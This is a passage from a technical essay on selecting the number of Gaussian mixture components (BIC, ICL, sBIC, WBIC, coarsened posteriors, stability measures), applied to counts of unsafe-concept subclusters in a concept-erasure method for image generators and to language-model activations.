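Many publications, including that of Gong and colleagues, multiply AIC and BIC by −2, so that the smallest value wins.

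The Akaike information criterion (AIC) estimates how well the fitted density will predict new data. In a regular model, an unnecessary parameter fits noise, which on average raises the log-likelihood of the fitted data by half a nat and lowers that of new data by half a nat. AIC therefore subtracts one nat per parameter from the log-likelihood. Celeux, Frühwirth-Schnatter and Robert (2018), in *Model Selection for Mixture Models*, report that AIC has a marked tendency to overestimate the number of components.

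Held-out likelihood measures predictive accuracy directly, by fitting the mixture to one part of the data and evaluating it on the rest. It assumes that the two parts are independent. Randomly splitting prompts built from templates violates this assumption because the same phrases appear in both parts, so a component that fits a single phrase will look like a real pattern.

BIC approximates the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the data under K components, averaged over the parameter values that a prior distribution allows. Even an accurate marginal likelihood may not determine K. Celeux and colleagues estimated it by simulation for three standard data sets, and each time it was practically equal for two values of K. These were three and four for two of the data sets, and five and six for the third. A prior that favours fewer components then gave odds of between four and six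 to one for the smaller number.

The silhouette score does not use a probability model. It is undefined for a single cluster, so it can never select K = 1. Splitting a single one-dimensional Gaussian at its mean gives an average score of about 0.55, which could be mistaken for evidence of two clusters. The gap statistic, by contrast, can select K = 1.

An older approach, agglomerative clustering, starts with every point as its own cluster, repeatedly merges the two closest, and records the merges in a tree diagram called a dendrogram. Cutting the tree at a chosen height gives the number of clusters. In 2023, researchers applied this to the images that most strongly activated individual neurons in an image classifier. One neuron had two clusters at cut heights between about 14 and 17, and one cluster above 17. Another had three at a height of 15 and two between 16 and 28. BIC replaces the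 chosen height with a threshold derived from the sample size and the number of parameters.

### Why BIC and ICL disagree

The integrated completed likelihood (ICL) subtracts the entropy of the assignments from BIC, so it penalises components that overlap. *Choosing the number of clusters in a finite mixture model* (2014) describes BIC as estimating the number of components and ICL as estimating the number of clusters that appear in the data.

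A mixture of two equal Gaussians on a line, with a common standard deviation σ and means D apart, shows where they part. In a large sample, moving from one component to two raises the log-likelihood per point by ½ ln(1 + D²/4σ²) − I, where I is the information that a point's position gives about its group. The entropy penalty per point is ln 2 − I. When ICL subtracts the penalty from the gain, I cancels, and two components win only if

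½ ln(1 + D²/4σ²) > ln 2,

which means that D must exceed 2√3 σ, or about 3.46σ. However many points the analyst collects, ICL merges groups that are closer than that. BIC has no such limit, and at D = 2σ it selects two components from roughly 1,000 points. Between 2σ and 3.46σ, the density has two peaks and ICL still reports one cluster, so ICL does not count peaks either.

BIC and ICL also disagree on the Old Faithful data, which have two dense regions but take three Gaussians to fit. Celeux and colleagues found that BIC selects three components by a small margin, while ICL clearly selects two. *Estimation and Model Selection for Model-Based Clustering with the Conditional Classification Likelihood* (2012) describes ICL as more robust than BIC to non-Gaussian components. An analyst can't tell from the sample whether to expect overlapping subconcepts, which ICL would merge, or irregularly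 shaped ones, which BIC would split into surplus components.

Other methods can disagree with BIC far more. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined an earlier claim that language models' metaphors for time form just two clusters. It used embeddings of 2,150 responses from 43 models. Embeddings are vectors that a separate model computes from finished text, so these results concern outputs, not activations. BIC selected 42 components with 128 dimensions and 44 with 256. A method based on connected dense regions found five clusters, and one based on a graph of nearest neighbours suggested four.

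Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2% of the responses, alongside a long tail of rarer comparisons. They conclude only that there are more than two clusters, which is the one result the methods share. That seems right, because there is no reason in the data to prefer 42 clusters to four until someone defines a cluster.

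### The price of one more component

BIC favors adding a component with p parameters only when this raises the log-likelihood by more than (p/2) ln n, where n is the sample size. With 10 dimensions and diagonal covariance, a new component has one weight, ten means and ten variances, so p = 21. The threshold is then about 72.5 nats at n = 1,000, or 0.0725 per point, and about 121 nats at n = 100,000, or 0.0012 per point. A pattern sixty times weaker is enough at the larger sample size, so the count can grow with the sample. Under AIC, the threshold is 21 nats at any sample size.

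This penalty depends on the covariance assumption. With full covariance in the same 10 dimensions, p rises to 66 and the penalty at n = 1,000 rises to 228 nats. Suppose the data contain two equal groups, each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, whose means are 4 apart along one axis. Separating them raises the log-likelihood by about 172 nats. This exceeds the penalty with diagonal covariance, so BIC selects two components. With full covariance, BIC selects one, because the gain is below the penalty even after adding the roughly 33 nats due to chance.

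The differences become very large in the full activation space of a language model. *Spatial Covariance Constraints for Gaussian Mixture Models* (Lu, Malott and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways to reduce the number of covariance parameters, including the mixture of factor analyzers, which lets each component tilt in r directions. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) fits this model to language-model activations, with K and r set beforehand. The table shows the BIC penalty for adding one component in 4,096 dimensions with a million points.

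| Covariance | Parameters per component | Nats needed | Nats per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 8,193 | 57,000 | 0.057 |
| Factor analyzers, r = 10 | 49,108 | 339,000 | 0.34 |
| Full | 8,394,753 | 58 million | 58 |

The covariance assumption alone can change the number of clusters BIC selects from 50 to one, even when the groups do not overlap. Suppose a million activations come from 50 equal groups. Each group's mean is +0.5 or −0.5 in every coordinate, with the signs drawn at random, and its points scatter around that mean with a standard deviation of 1. Any two groups are then about 45 standard deviations apart. With diagonal covariance, BIC selects 50 components if EM finds the best fit. With full covariance, separating all 50 groups improves the fit by about 71 nats per point over a single Gaussian, but the penalty for the 49 extra components is about 2,840. Splitting the data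 into two halves improves the fit by about 30, with a penalty of 58, so BIC selects one component.

### The smallest group that BIC keeps

The same threshold gives a rough minimum size for a subgroup. If giving m points their own component gains g nats for each of them on average, BIC keeps them separate only when

m × g > (p/2) ln n.

The gain g depends on how far the subgroup lies from the rest, and on how well a stretched main component could cover it.

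In the example with 10 dimensions, diagonal covariance and 1,000 points, numerical integration shows that a subgroup 4 standard deviations away along one axis needs at least about 30 points for the criterion to select a second component. At 6 standard deviations, fewer than ten points are enough. At 3, even two equal halves improve the log-likelihood by only about 62 nats. Chance adds roughly ten more, which makes the criterion about equally likely to select one component or two, even though the density has two peaks at that distance.

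With 100,000 points, the minimum at 4 standard deviations rises to about 75 points but falls from 3% of the sample to less than 0.1%. A rare subconcept with 20 prompts out of 1,000 could therefore be merged into a neighbouring cluster, then reappear when the auditor collects more prompts in the same proportions. In an audit of dangerous content, missing a small group this way may matter more than finding an extra component.

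### Why the derivation of BIC fails for mixtures

BIC's penalty comes from an approximation to the marginal likelihood. In a regular model with ν parameters, the likelihood has one sharp peak whose width shrinks like 1/√n in every direction. The peak's volume therefore shrinks like n^(−ν/2), and taking logarithms gives the penalty (ν/2) ln n.

With a surplus component, many different parameter values give the same distribution, so this peak becomes a ridge. Statisticians call such models singular. The ridge has more volume than BIC's formula accounts for, so BIC's penalty is too large. The correct penalty is λ ln n plus smaller terms, where λ is called the learning coefficient.

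Drton and Plummer illustrate this with a mixture of two Gaussians whose variances are known to be 1. The model has three parameters, so BIC uses λ = 3/2. They simulated data sets of 50 to 100 points and measured the slope of twice the log marginal likelihood, relative to the true density, against ln n. With data from two well-separated components, the slope was −2.98, close to the −3 that BIC predicts. With data from a single Gaussian, it was −1.62, close to the −1.5 (λ = 3/4) given by the theory for singular models. For single-Gaussian data at n = 1,000, BIC would penalize the second component by about 5.2 nats too much, understating the odds in its favor by a factor of about 180.

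### Why BIC can still find the right number

*An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025) describes AIC and BIC as not valid for singular models. This is true of their derivation, but a criterion can select the right K even if it approximates the marginal likelihood poorly. Keribin proved in 2000 that BIC is consistent for mixtures under certain conditions, meaning that the probability of selecting the true K tends to one as the sample grows.

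A model with too few components loses a fixed amount of log-likelihood per point, so the total loss grows in proportion to n and eventually exceeds any penalty that grows like ln n. If the model has too many components, the gain from fitting noise stays bounded while the penalty keeps growing. Keribin's proof assumes a known upper limit on K, components of exactly the right family, and component densities with up to five well-behaved derivatives. *Model-based Clustering* stresses that the component densities must also stay bounded, which rules out components that collapse onto a single point.

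Nguyen and Nguyen weaken the smoothness conditions by making the penalty slightly larger. One version of their penalty equals BIC's for samples of up to about 3.8 million points, so they regard the result as support for using BIC in practice.

Consistency guarantees little for a particular sample, though. According to *Consistent order estimation and minimal penalties* (2010), a penalty can be consistent if it grows faster than ln ln n and more slowly than n. Both a tenth of BIC's penalty and ten times BIC's penalty meet this condition. At n = 1,000 in the 10-dimensional example, they would penalize each component by 7 and 725 nats, respectively.

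Nguyen and Nguyen also prove that no criterion can be best at both estimating the density and finding the right K. In a simple Gaussian mixture family, an AIC-like criterion achieves the lowest possible worst-case error in the estimated density, up to a constant factor. Every consistent criterion, meaning one whose probability of choosing the right K approaches one as the sample grows, has a worst-case error that is larger by a factor that grows without limit. An analyst therefore has to decide which aim matters more.

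When the data do not come from any mixture in the candidate set, there is no correct K. Nguyen and Nguyen show that, with enough data, AIC, BIC and similar criteria then select a K whose best mixture comes closest to the true density, usually the largest K considered. This explains two findings that seem to conflict. Drton and Plummer report that BIC tends to select too few components, a result that concerns moderate-sized samples from a true mixture. Celeux and colleagues report that on real data BIC often selects many components, or even the highest number proposed. No finite mixture fits such data exactly, and the same is almost certainly true of activations.

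### What the singular criteria repair

The analyst can't simply replace ν/2 with the correct λ, because λ depends on the true number of components, which is what the analyst wants to know. For each K, Drton and Plummer's singular BIC (sBIC) instead computes one approximation to the marginal likelihood for every possible true number up to K. It then averages these approximations, weighting each by the support for the corresponding model. The calculation starts at K = 1 and works upwards, solving a quadratic equation with one positive root at each step.

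In one test, Drton and Plummer simulated data from four equally common binomial distributions, with 30 trials each and success probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. They repeated the selection 200 times at sample sizes of 50, 200 and 500, and sBIC identified four components at smaller sample sizes than BIC did. Robert and Rousseau (2016) object in *Some comments about A Bayesian criterion for singular models* that the values of λ must be known in advance, which limits the method to a few kinds of model.

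For Gaussians with unknown variances, Drton and Plummer use upper bounds on λ instead. If one-dimensional data have one component, the bound gives a second component a penalty of ½ ln n instead of BIC's 1½ ln n, or 3.5 nats instead of 10.4 at n = 1,000. The same reasoning for 10 dimensions and diagonal covariance gives 3.5 nats instead of 72.5. But a surplus component in 10 dimensions raises the log-likelihood by ten nats or more by chance, so sBIC with this bound would probably select too many components. The theory treats the chance gain as a constant that the penalty eventually outgrows, but a penalty of ½ ln n reaches ten nats only at about half a billion points.

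The statistician Sumio Watanabe proposed two criteria that do not need λ in advance. The widely applicable BIC (WBIC) averages the log-likelihood over a distribution of parameter values that gives the data a weight of 1/ln n instead of the usual 1. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) proves that the leading terms of WBIC match those of the marginal likelihood even for singular models, and that WBIC reduces to BIC for regular ones. Like AIC, the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) estimates the error on new data.

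Both of Watanabe's criteria require sampling from the distribution of the parameters, which is slow for large models. *Discussion of* (2016), a response to Drton and Plummer, found that WBIC tends to overestimate the marginal likelihood of Gaussian mixtures and can be sensitive to the prior. Like sBIC, these criteria correct an approximation, but they don't solve the problem of components that aren't Gaussian.

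### The counts for unsafe concepts

Gaussian Core LoRA removes unsafe concepts from image generators using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable matrices to a frozen network. Gong and colleagues vary the effect of these matrices according to each prompt's responsibilities under a Gaussian mixture, and use BIC to choose K for each concept.

| Concept | K |
|---|---|
| Hate | 3 |
| Harassment | 3 |
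| Illegal activity | 4 |
| Self-harm | 4 |
| Sexual | 4 |
| Shocking | 4 |
| Violence | 5 |

Gong and colleagues do not state how many dimensions remained after PCA, and BIC's penalty for each added component depends heavily on that number. With their 1,000 prompts per concept, the penalty is 72.5 nats in 10 dimensions, 349 in 50 and 694 in 100. BIC also assumes that the prompts are independent, but they share templates and phrases, so it probably overstates the evidence for each component.

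They describe the candidate values of K only as "a small candidate set". Because BIC often selects the largest candidate on real data, it matters whether five was the largest for "violence". They fit seven components to "violence" in a separate test, but do not say whether seven was among the values BIC could select.

The selected K also doesn't show how unequal the components are. Gong and colleagues report the entropy of the components' average responsibilities, as a fraction of its maximum. For "hate" it is 0.34, which implies that the largest of the three components accounts for between 88% and 91% of the prompts, so describing "hate" as a concept with three subconcepts is misleading. For "sexual" it is 0.41, so one of the four components accounts for roughly three quarters of the prompts or more. "Violence", at 0.68, is more evenly divided, with about the same entropy as three components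 of equal size.

Two other experiments come closer to testing K against known categories, and K fell short in both. BIC selected 30 components for prompts naming 50 celebrities and 22 for prompts naming 50 artists' styles. If each set also contained about 1,000 prompts, each celebrity or artist would have about 20, which is near the size at which BIC merges a group into another. The components may also reflect similarities between prompts that name different people.

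Gong and colleagues also checked whether the components matter for editing the model. For each unsafe prompt, they computed the gradient of the training loss, which gives the direction to change the LoRA weights so that the model treats the prompt like a safe rewrite of it. For "sexual", the average cosine similarity between two prompts' gradients was 0.24 when the prompts were in the same component and 0.12 when they were in different ones. For "violence", the figures were 0.21 and 0.06.

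This is useful evidence because the gradients come from the image-generating part of the model, not the space where the mixture was fitted. The components do capture something that matters for editing. But if the gradients change gradually as the prompts change, any five compact regions cut from a continuous cloud would also show more agreement between neighbours than between distant prompts. Comparing the result with other values of K, or with arbitrary compact regions, would help separate the two explanations. Gong and colleagues report the check only for these two concepts, each at the selected K.

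The paper compares values of K by how well the finished method works. On "violence", a classifier still judged 7.8% of the generated images unsafe with three components, 5.5% with five and 5.8% with seven. Each figure is based on 400 images, so the difference between five and seven is one image. The nine-image difference between three and five is also within the range of chance. Image quality on harmless prompts got slightly worse with each increase in K. Five is therefore a reasonable setting for the method, but these results don't show that there are five kinds of violence.

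Gong and colleagues do not report testing whether K changes under resampling. They fitted the mixture once for each concept, before training the LoRA weights, and do not give the BIC for the values of K they rejected. Another 1,000 prompts from the same templates might have produced four or six components for "violence".

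## Why more data can produce more clusters

When the true groups in the data are not exactly Gaussian, the estimated number of components in a Gaussian mixture can keep growing with the sample instead of approaching their number. This happens because extra components keep improving the fit. Gong and colleagues found five components for "violence" using 1,000 prompts, and 10,000 prompts from the same templates might yield more.

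### The theorem and its premises

Cai and colleagues proved a theorem to this effect for Bayesian mixture models. The analyst chooses a prior, which assigns a probability to each K = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a distribution over the weights, means and covariances for each K. Combining the prior with N data points produces the posterior, which includes an updated probability for each K.

The theorem assumes that the points are independent draws from a distribution f₀ that is not a finite mixture of distributions from the assumed family, though f₀ can be arbitrarily close to such a mixture.

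Finite mixtures must still be able to approximate f₀ arbitrarily well. The theorem measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, ∫ f₀ log(f₀/f), which is how much higher the log-likelihood of a data point from f₀ is under f₀ than under a mixture f, on average, in nats. For every ε > 0, the prior must give positive probability to mixtures whose divergence from f₀ is below ε.

The family of components must also meet three conditions. A small change in the parameters must change a component only slightly. Finite mixtures must be identifiable. When a component's parameters go to infinity or approach the edge of their range, the component must either spread out until its probability escapes to infinity or collapse onto a set with no volume. Cai and colleagues show that Gaussians with free means and full covariance matrices meet these conditions.

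Under these premises, the posterior probability of every fixed number of components K tends to zero as the sample size N grows. Five components may be the most probable count at one sample size, but with enough data the probability of five falls close to zero, as does the probability of 50 or 500.

The proof first uses a theorem that Lorraine Schwartz published in 1965, which implies that the posterior concentrates on densities close to f₀. Cai and colleagues then show that, for any K, mixtures with at most K components cannot come arbitrarily close to f₀. Suppose that a sequence of such mixtures did converge to f₀. If their parameters stay within bounds, the limit is also a mixture with at most K components, because components can merge in the limit but cannot increase in number. Then f₀ would be a finite mixture, which contradicts the first premise. If the parameters of some component instead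 go out of bounds while it keeps its weight, part of the probability moves off to infinity or concentrates on a set with no volume. The mixtures then cannot converge to f₀, which has an ordinary density. The posterior probability of K or fewer components therefore goes to zero as the data grow.

### How the count grows

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, attribute the growth in the number of clusters to the same imbalance that affects BIC, where even a tiny gain in fit per data point eventually outweighs a penalty that grows only like ln N.

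A single group of points drawn from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, is an example. The best single Gaussian has an expected log-likelihood 0.072 nats per point below that of the true distribution. With 50 points the gap totals 3.6 nats, less than BIC's penalty of 5.9 for a second component, so BIC will usually select one. With 1,000 points the gap is 72 nats and the penalty is 10.4. Two Gaussians with the same centre and different widths close about nine tenths of the gap, which is enough to justify the second component. The remaining gap, less than 0.008 nats per point, is too small to justify a third component at 1,000 points but large enough at 10,000. BIC's count therefore rises from one to two to at least three as the sample grows, although the points still come from the same distribution.

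Cai and colleagues ran the corresponding Bayesian experiment. They drew samples of 50, 200, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 points, each containing the previous one, from one or two groups. As the samples grew, the posterior for the number of clusters settled on the correct number when the groups were Gaussian, but moved to larger and larger values when they were Laplace.

They also added points from a Laplace distribution centred at 0 to data from a mixture of two Gaussians, centred at 5 and 10. The posterior shifted towards higher cluster counts whether the added points made up 10% of the data or only 1%. Because these points form their own group, three is a reasonable count, and only growth beyond three reflects the group's non-Gaussian shape.

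Their real data covered 558 genes in each of 3,008 mouse brain cells. A Gaussian mixture with diagonal covariance matched the known number of cell types when they used only 100 cells, but the count grew as they added more. They found the same pattern in lung tissue, where the whole data set has only 203 samples. The match at 100 cells is weak support for the method, because a count that keeps rising is likely to pass the true number at some sample size, and an analyst who does not know the true number cannot tell which sample size that is.

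The posterior doesn't show the problem either. At any one large sample size, it can concentrate on a few values of K, which makes the estimate look certain.

### When the search has an upper limit

In practice, analysts search up to some largest K, and Cai and colleagues prove a companion result for priors that rule out anything higher. If the posterior concentrates around densities that need the full number of components, as it typically does when the family is wrong, the probability of the largest K tends to one. They tested this on data from two groups, with a prior that treated K = 1 to 6 as equally likely. The posterior settled on two when the data were Gaussian and on six, the largest K allowed, when they were Laplace.

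In the Laplace case, the result was the limit the analyst had chosen. The theorem concerns posteriors, but Nguyen and Nguyen's results imply that BIC shares this tendency. The range of the search should therefore be published with K. If K equals the largest candidate, the obvious check is to extend the range. A K below the limit is less suspect, but it may only mean that the sample is still too small to push the count higher.

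### Dirichlet processes and priors on the number of components

Many analysts avoid choosing K by using a Dirichlet process mixture, which has infinitely many components, though a finite sample uses only some of them. In one description of its prior, points are added one at a time, and each new point joins an existing cluster with probability proportional to the cluster's size or starts a new one with probability proportional to a constant α. Under the prior alone, the expected number of clusters therefore grows roughly like α ln N for N points. With α = 1, it is about 7.5 for 1,000 points and 9.8 for 10,000.

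Miller and Harrison (2013), in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, proved that the posterior number of clusters in a Pitman-Yor process mixture does not concentrate on the true number of components, even when the data come from a finite mixture of exactly the assumed family, such as multivariate Gaussians. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) generalises the result. A Dirichlet process gives the wrong count because its prior favours a few large clusters and many tiny ones, so it adds tiny clusters to data that do not contain them. In the theorem of Cai and colleagues, by contrast, the prior allows the right number, and the count is wrong because the components have the wrong shape.

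Miller and Harrison (2015), in *Mixture Models with a Prior on the Number of Components*, instead place a prior directly on K. They draw K, for example from a geometric distribution, and then draw K weights from a symmetric distribution. When points are added one at a time, the chance of starting a new cluster falls quickly enough for the number of clusters to settle at K. This prior also makes clusters of broadly similar size more likely, which matters to an auditor looking for a rare subconcept. On up to 1,000 points from three Gaussians, the posterior concentrated on three clusters, while the Dirichlet process kept adding tiny ones.

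A posterior over K also shows how uncertain the count is, which a single estimate does not. For the speeds of 82 galaxies, a standard test case, Miller and Harrison give a probability of about 19% each to five and six components, 15% to seven and 14% to four.

Miller and Harrison's model finds the right K when the component family is correct, but the theorem of Cai and colleagues applies to it. Miller and Harrison themselves warned that they expected the count to grow without bound when the data are not a finite mixture of Gaussians. They also note that some clusters, such as groups of images or documents, are "purely notional", so asking for their true number is meaningless. They contrast these with electrical recordings from several nerve cells, where there is a true number of sources. Kinds of violence in a text encoder could be notional, or there could be a true number of them.

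### How much this matters at ordinary sample sizes

The theorem describes the limit of infinite data and gives no rate, so it can't be used to work out how wrong a count from 1,000 points is. Cai and colleagues accept that a count may still be useful in a finite sample if the analyst allows for its dependence on sample size. Small samples offer some protection because small mismatches between the model and the data can't be detected in them. Miller and Harrison, for instance, found three clusters among 72 leukaemia patients, matching the three known types, although their model's diagonal covariances were surely wrong for 1,081 genes.

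Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, asked how much this inconsistency should worry practitioners. They simulated 50 data sets of 10,000 points from four Gaussians, one tilted and one holding only 1% of the points. The Dirichlet process overcounted slightly. Its extra clusters were small and appeared in some posterior samples but not others, so summarising the samples by a single typical clustering could remove them. Two of the summary methods returned four clusters for all 50 data sets.

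The same summaries did not correct for a wrong component shape. With diagonal covariance, even the most consistent method usually gave seven clusters, and in one examined fit, four axis-aligned Gaussians covered the single tilted one. *A discomfort-informed adaptive Gibbs sampler for finite mixture models* (2025) reports five components for 1,000 points from almost the same mixture, also with diagonal covariance. The algorithms differ, but the two results are consistent with the expected increase in the number of clusters as the sample grows.

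Chaumeny and colleagues also returned to the mouse cells, keeping the ten most variable genes. Biologists recognise seven cell types in these data.

| Model | Most probable K, full covariance | Most probable K, diagonal covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Prior on the number of components | 8 | 16 |
| Dirichlet process | 8 | 18 |

The covariance assumption mattered far more than the choice between the two priors. A count of eight is close to the correct seven, but it is little evidence that the model found the right groups, because the clusters matched the cell types poorly. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement between two groupings and about 0 for chance agreement, was about 0.38 with full covariance and 0.34 with diagonal covariance.

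Chaumeny and colleagues conjecture that misspecified mixtures mostly split true clusters, so the results remain interpretable. They acknowledge that they tested only restricted Gaussians, not data of an entirely different shape. Splitting can still do harm when K has an upper limit. Suppose 980 of 1,000 prompts form a single Laplace-shaped group and the other 20 form a rare subconcept. Splitting the large group gains about 64 nats. Giving the rare group its own component gains more only if its prompts contribute over 3.2 nats each on average. If the limit allows only one more component, the fit may therefore split the large group and leave the rare one hidden.

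Overcounting can also happen in small samples. *Semiparametric robust mixture of experts based on nonparametric maximum likelihood* (2026) tests mixtures of regression models on 200 points from two groups, with the number of groups chosen from one, two and three. When the errors were not Gaussian, the standard model tended to give too many groups, particularly when the data contained outliers. A version that estimated the shape of the errors from the data recovered the groups better.

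### Estimators that tolerate some misfit

Several statisticians have proposed methods that ignore small departures from the assumed shape. Miller and Dunson's coarsened posterior treats the observed data as a slightly corrupted version of ideal data that follow the model exactly. It conditions on the ideal data lying within some distance of the observed points, rather than on the observed points themselves. The analyst sets a parameter α, which makes the tolerated KL divergence 1/α on average.

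In practice, the method raises the likelihood to the power 1/(1 + N/α), which makes N points count as N/(1 + N/α) points, a number that never exceeds α. Miller and Dunson applied it to two skewed groups with α = 100. As the sample grew from 20 to 10,000 points, the ordinary posterior favoured more and more components, while the coarsened one still favoured two.

Miller and Dunson's second example, the speeds of 4,215 galaxies, has no known correct number of clusters. With α between about 100 and 500, the components matched the three or four large groups visible in a histogram. Larger values of α gave more components, and the ordinary posterior split the large groups into many small ones. Miller and Dunson offer no way to estimate α from the data. *Coarsened mixtures of hierarchical skew normal kernels for flow cytometry analyses* (2020) adds that the kinds of misfit the method allows for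 depend on the measure of distance, which the analyst also has to choose.

Coarsening also makes rare groups harder to find. With α = 100, a sample of 1,000 prompts counts as 91, and a subconcept with 20 prompts counts as fewer than two.

Li and Huggins (2024), in *Structurally Aware Robust Model Selection for Mixtures*, apply the tolerance to each component separately. For each K, they fit the mixture, assign the points to components, and estimate the divergence Dₖ between the nₖ points in component k and the Gaussian fitted to them. They then choose the K that minimises

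Σ nₖ max(0, Dₖ − ρ) + λK,

where ρ is the tolerated misfit and λ is a small penalty. A component costs nothing beyond λ as long as its misfit stays below ρ, so the method returns roughly the smallest K at which every component fits well enough. Li and Huggins prove that it finds the true K in large samples under two main conditions. With the right K, every component must fit within ρ, and with any smaller K, the whole mixture must fit badly.

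In Li and Huggins's tests with two skewed groups, BIC selected too many components. The coarsened posterior selected two when the groups were equally large and equally skewed, but added components when one was much more skewed than the other. Their own method selected two in every case and took about a minute, compared with 140 minutes for the coarsened posterior.

Li, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*, extend the approach to other models and state its limits more precisely. Their guarantee requires a clear gap between the data and every model with too few components. An exact mixture of four Gaussians can fail this requirement if a mixture of three closely approximates it. A method that tolerates small misfits cannot then find all four components, although ordinary criteria would with enough data.

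### What the tolerance decides

The choice of tolerance ρ partly determines how many clusters are counted. The earlier single Laplace group differs from its best-fitting Gaussian by 0.072 nats per point. Two equal Gaussian groups three standard deviations apart, whose density has two peaks, differ from their best-fitting single Gaussian by about 0.062. No ρ can therefore keep the Laplace group whole and also separate the two Gaussian groups. The size of a misfit alone does not show whether it comes from an odd shape or from a missed subconcept.

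Li and Huggins suggest two ways to set ρ. One is to plot the criterion against ρ and take the first K that stays best over a wide range. This rule of thumb still requires someone to judge what counts as wide. The other is to calibrate ρ on similar data with known groups. They tested this on twelve sets of blood-cell measurements that experts had sorted by hand. In each of the first six, a ρ of about 1.16 gave the best agreement with the experts. Using that value as a guide, they matched the average accuracy of the coarsened posterior on the other six.

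That agreement means one tolerance can serve many data sets, which is an advantage over choosing K afresh for each. But 1.16 nats is very lenient. If the divergence is measured exactly, it allows one Gaussian to cover two equal round groups up to 12.6 standard deviations apart. A value suited to blood cells could therefore hide well-separated subconcepts in a network.

An auditor could calibrate ρ on activations whose categories are known, such as those from Gong and colleagues' prompts naming 50 celebrities. Using that value for "violence" would assume that activations for each kind of violence depart from a Gaussian shape about as much as those for each celebrity do. The divergence is also hard to estimate, because the number of points needed generally grows exponentially with the dimension. Li and Huggins recovered three groups in 50 dimensions by treating the coordinates as independent.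 That was reasonable for their simulated data, where the coordinates were weakly correlated, but may not be for activations.

### Whether activations are Gaussian mixtures

Activations from a language model or text encoder cannot follow a Gaussian mixture exactly. A finite vocabulary and a limited input length allow only finitely many inputs, so a network without added randomness produces only finitely many activations, whereas a Gaussian has positive density everywhere.

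Taken literally, this also means that the theorem of Cai and colleagues doesn't apply to activations, because it requires a distribution with a density. That doesn't make the count more trustworthy, since components can still collapse onto individual activations, with their variances shrinking to the software's lower bound. This could happen at realistic sample sizes when prompts are built from a few templates.

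Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, provide indirect evidence of how large the misfit is in GPT-2 and several Llama and Qwen models. They scaled the activations from 100,000 tokens of ordinary text to the same length, reduced them nonlinearly to 50 dimensions, and searched for dense regions of any shape. Their algorithm could leave tokens unassigned, and it placed a median of only 45% in clusters. This share fell from about 65% in early layers to 40% in later ones. The median score for cluster separation was 0.27 on a scale from −1 to 1.

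These results do not suggest a few compact, well-separated groups. A mixture model would also have to cover the unassigned tokens, and a diffuse background usually takes extra components. Specht and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that some structures in language models are curved and have several dimensions, and a Gaussian mixture can only follow a curve by placing several components along it. *From Directions to Regions* fits mixtures of factor analyzers with up to 32,000 components to activations, which makes sense if the components jointly cover a space rather than each matching a separate group.

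The evidence is indirect because Specht and colleagues did not test whether their clusters were Gaussian, and the nonlinear reduction can change a cluster's shape. They also studied all the tokens in a text, while a count of subconcepts covers only prompts that share one label, and those prompts may be more regular.

An auditor can check for this problem more directly than most scientists can, because new prompts are easy to generate. The auditor can fit the mixture to 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 prompts, with the same dimensions, covariance assumption and range of K, and plot the selected K against the sample size. If K rises steadily, the cause could be misfit or rare subconcepts that larger samples reveal. New components that split a large existing group into overlapping pieces suggest misfit, while a small component well away from the others is more likely to be a new group.

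## Whether a repeatable count is a correct one

If an auditor has no known categories to check a count against, they can at least test whether repeating the clustering gives the same count. Many studies take clustering stability as evidence that clusters are real, and some use it to choose K.

### Measuring agreement

Von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, describes the general procedure. For each K from 2 up to some maximum, the analyst

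1. makes many altered copies of the data, for example by drawing random subsamples or adding noise,
2. clusters each copy into K clusters,
3. compares the clusterings in pairs, on the points they share, and
4. averages the agreement over all pairs.

The procedure selects the K with the highest average agreement. The search starts at 2 because a single cluster always agrees perfectly with itself, so the procedure can never show that a concept has no subconcepts.

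The numbering of clusters is arbitrary, and cluster 1 in one run may be cluster 3 in the next. One solution is to try every renumbering and keep the one with the fewest mismatched points. Another is to ignore the numbers and count pairs of points, as the adjusted Rand index (ARI) does. Suppose the first clustering puts A pairs together, the second puts B pairs together, and S pairs are together in both. With N pairs in total,

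ARI = (S − E) / (M − E), where E = AB/N and M = (A + B)/2.

E is the overlap expected by chance, which is why unrelated clusterings score about 0.

For example, suppose one clustering splits ten points into groups of five and five, and a second moves one point to the other group, giving four and six. Then A = 20, B = 21, S = 16 and N = 45, so E is 9.33, M is 20.5 and the ARI is 0.60. The two clusterings agree on 80% of the pairs, but much of that agreement would occur by chance.

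Because the index counts pairs, large clusters dominate it. Suppose one clustering of 1,000 prompts has clusters of 500, 480 and 20, and a second merges the 20 into the 480. Their ARI is 0.96, although the second has lost a rare subconcept. An auditor therefore needs to check how often each cluster reappears, as well as the overall index.

Measures without a correction for chance can favour the wrong K. In *Estimating the Number of Clusters via Normalized Cluster Instability*, Haslbeck and Wulff (2016) used the share of pairs of points on which two clusterings disagree. With many clusters, both clusterings separate almost every pair, so disagreement falls whatever the data look like. For 150 points in three groups, disagreement had a local minimum at the correct K = 3 but was lower still from about K = 25. They corrected for this by dividing by the disagreement expected if points were assigned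 at random to clusters of the same sizes.

### What varies between runs

A count can change when the analyst collects different prompts, the clustering algorithm starts from a different guess, or the network is trained from a different seed. Each kind of variation needs its own test. *Do Waders, Swimmers, and Divers Exist?* (2026), a study of how visitors move through theme parks, tests the first two separately. It compares 300 random starts on the full data and clusters 1,000 random subsamples, each with 80% of the data.

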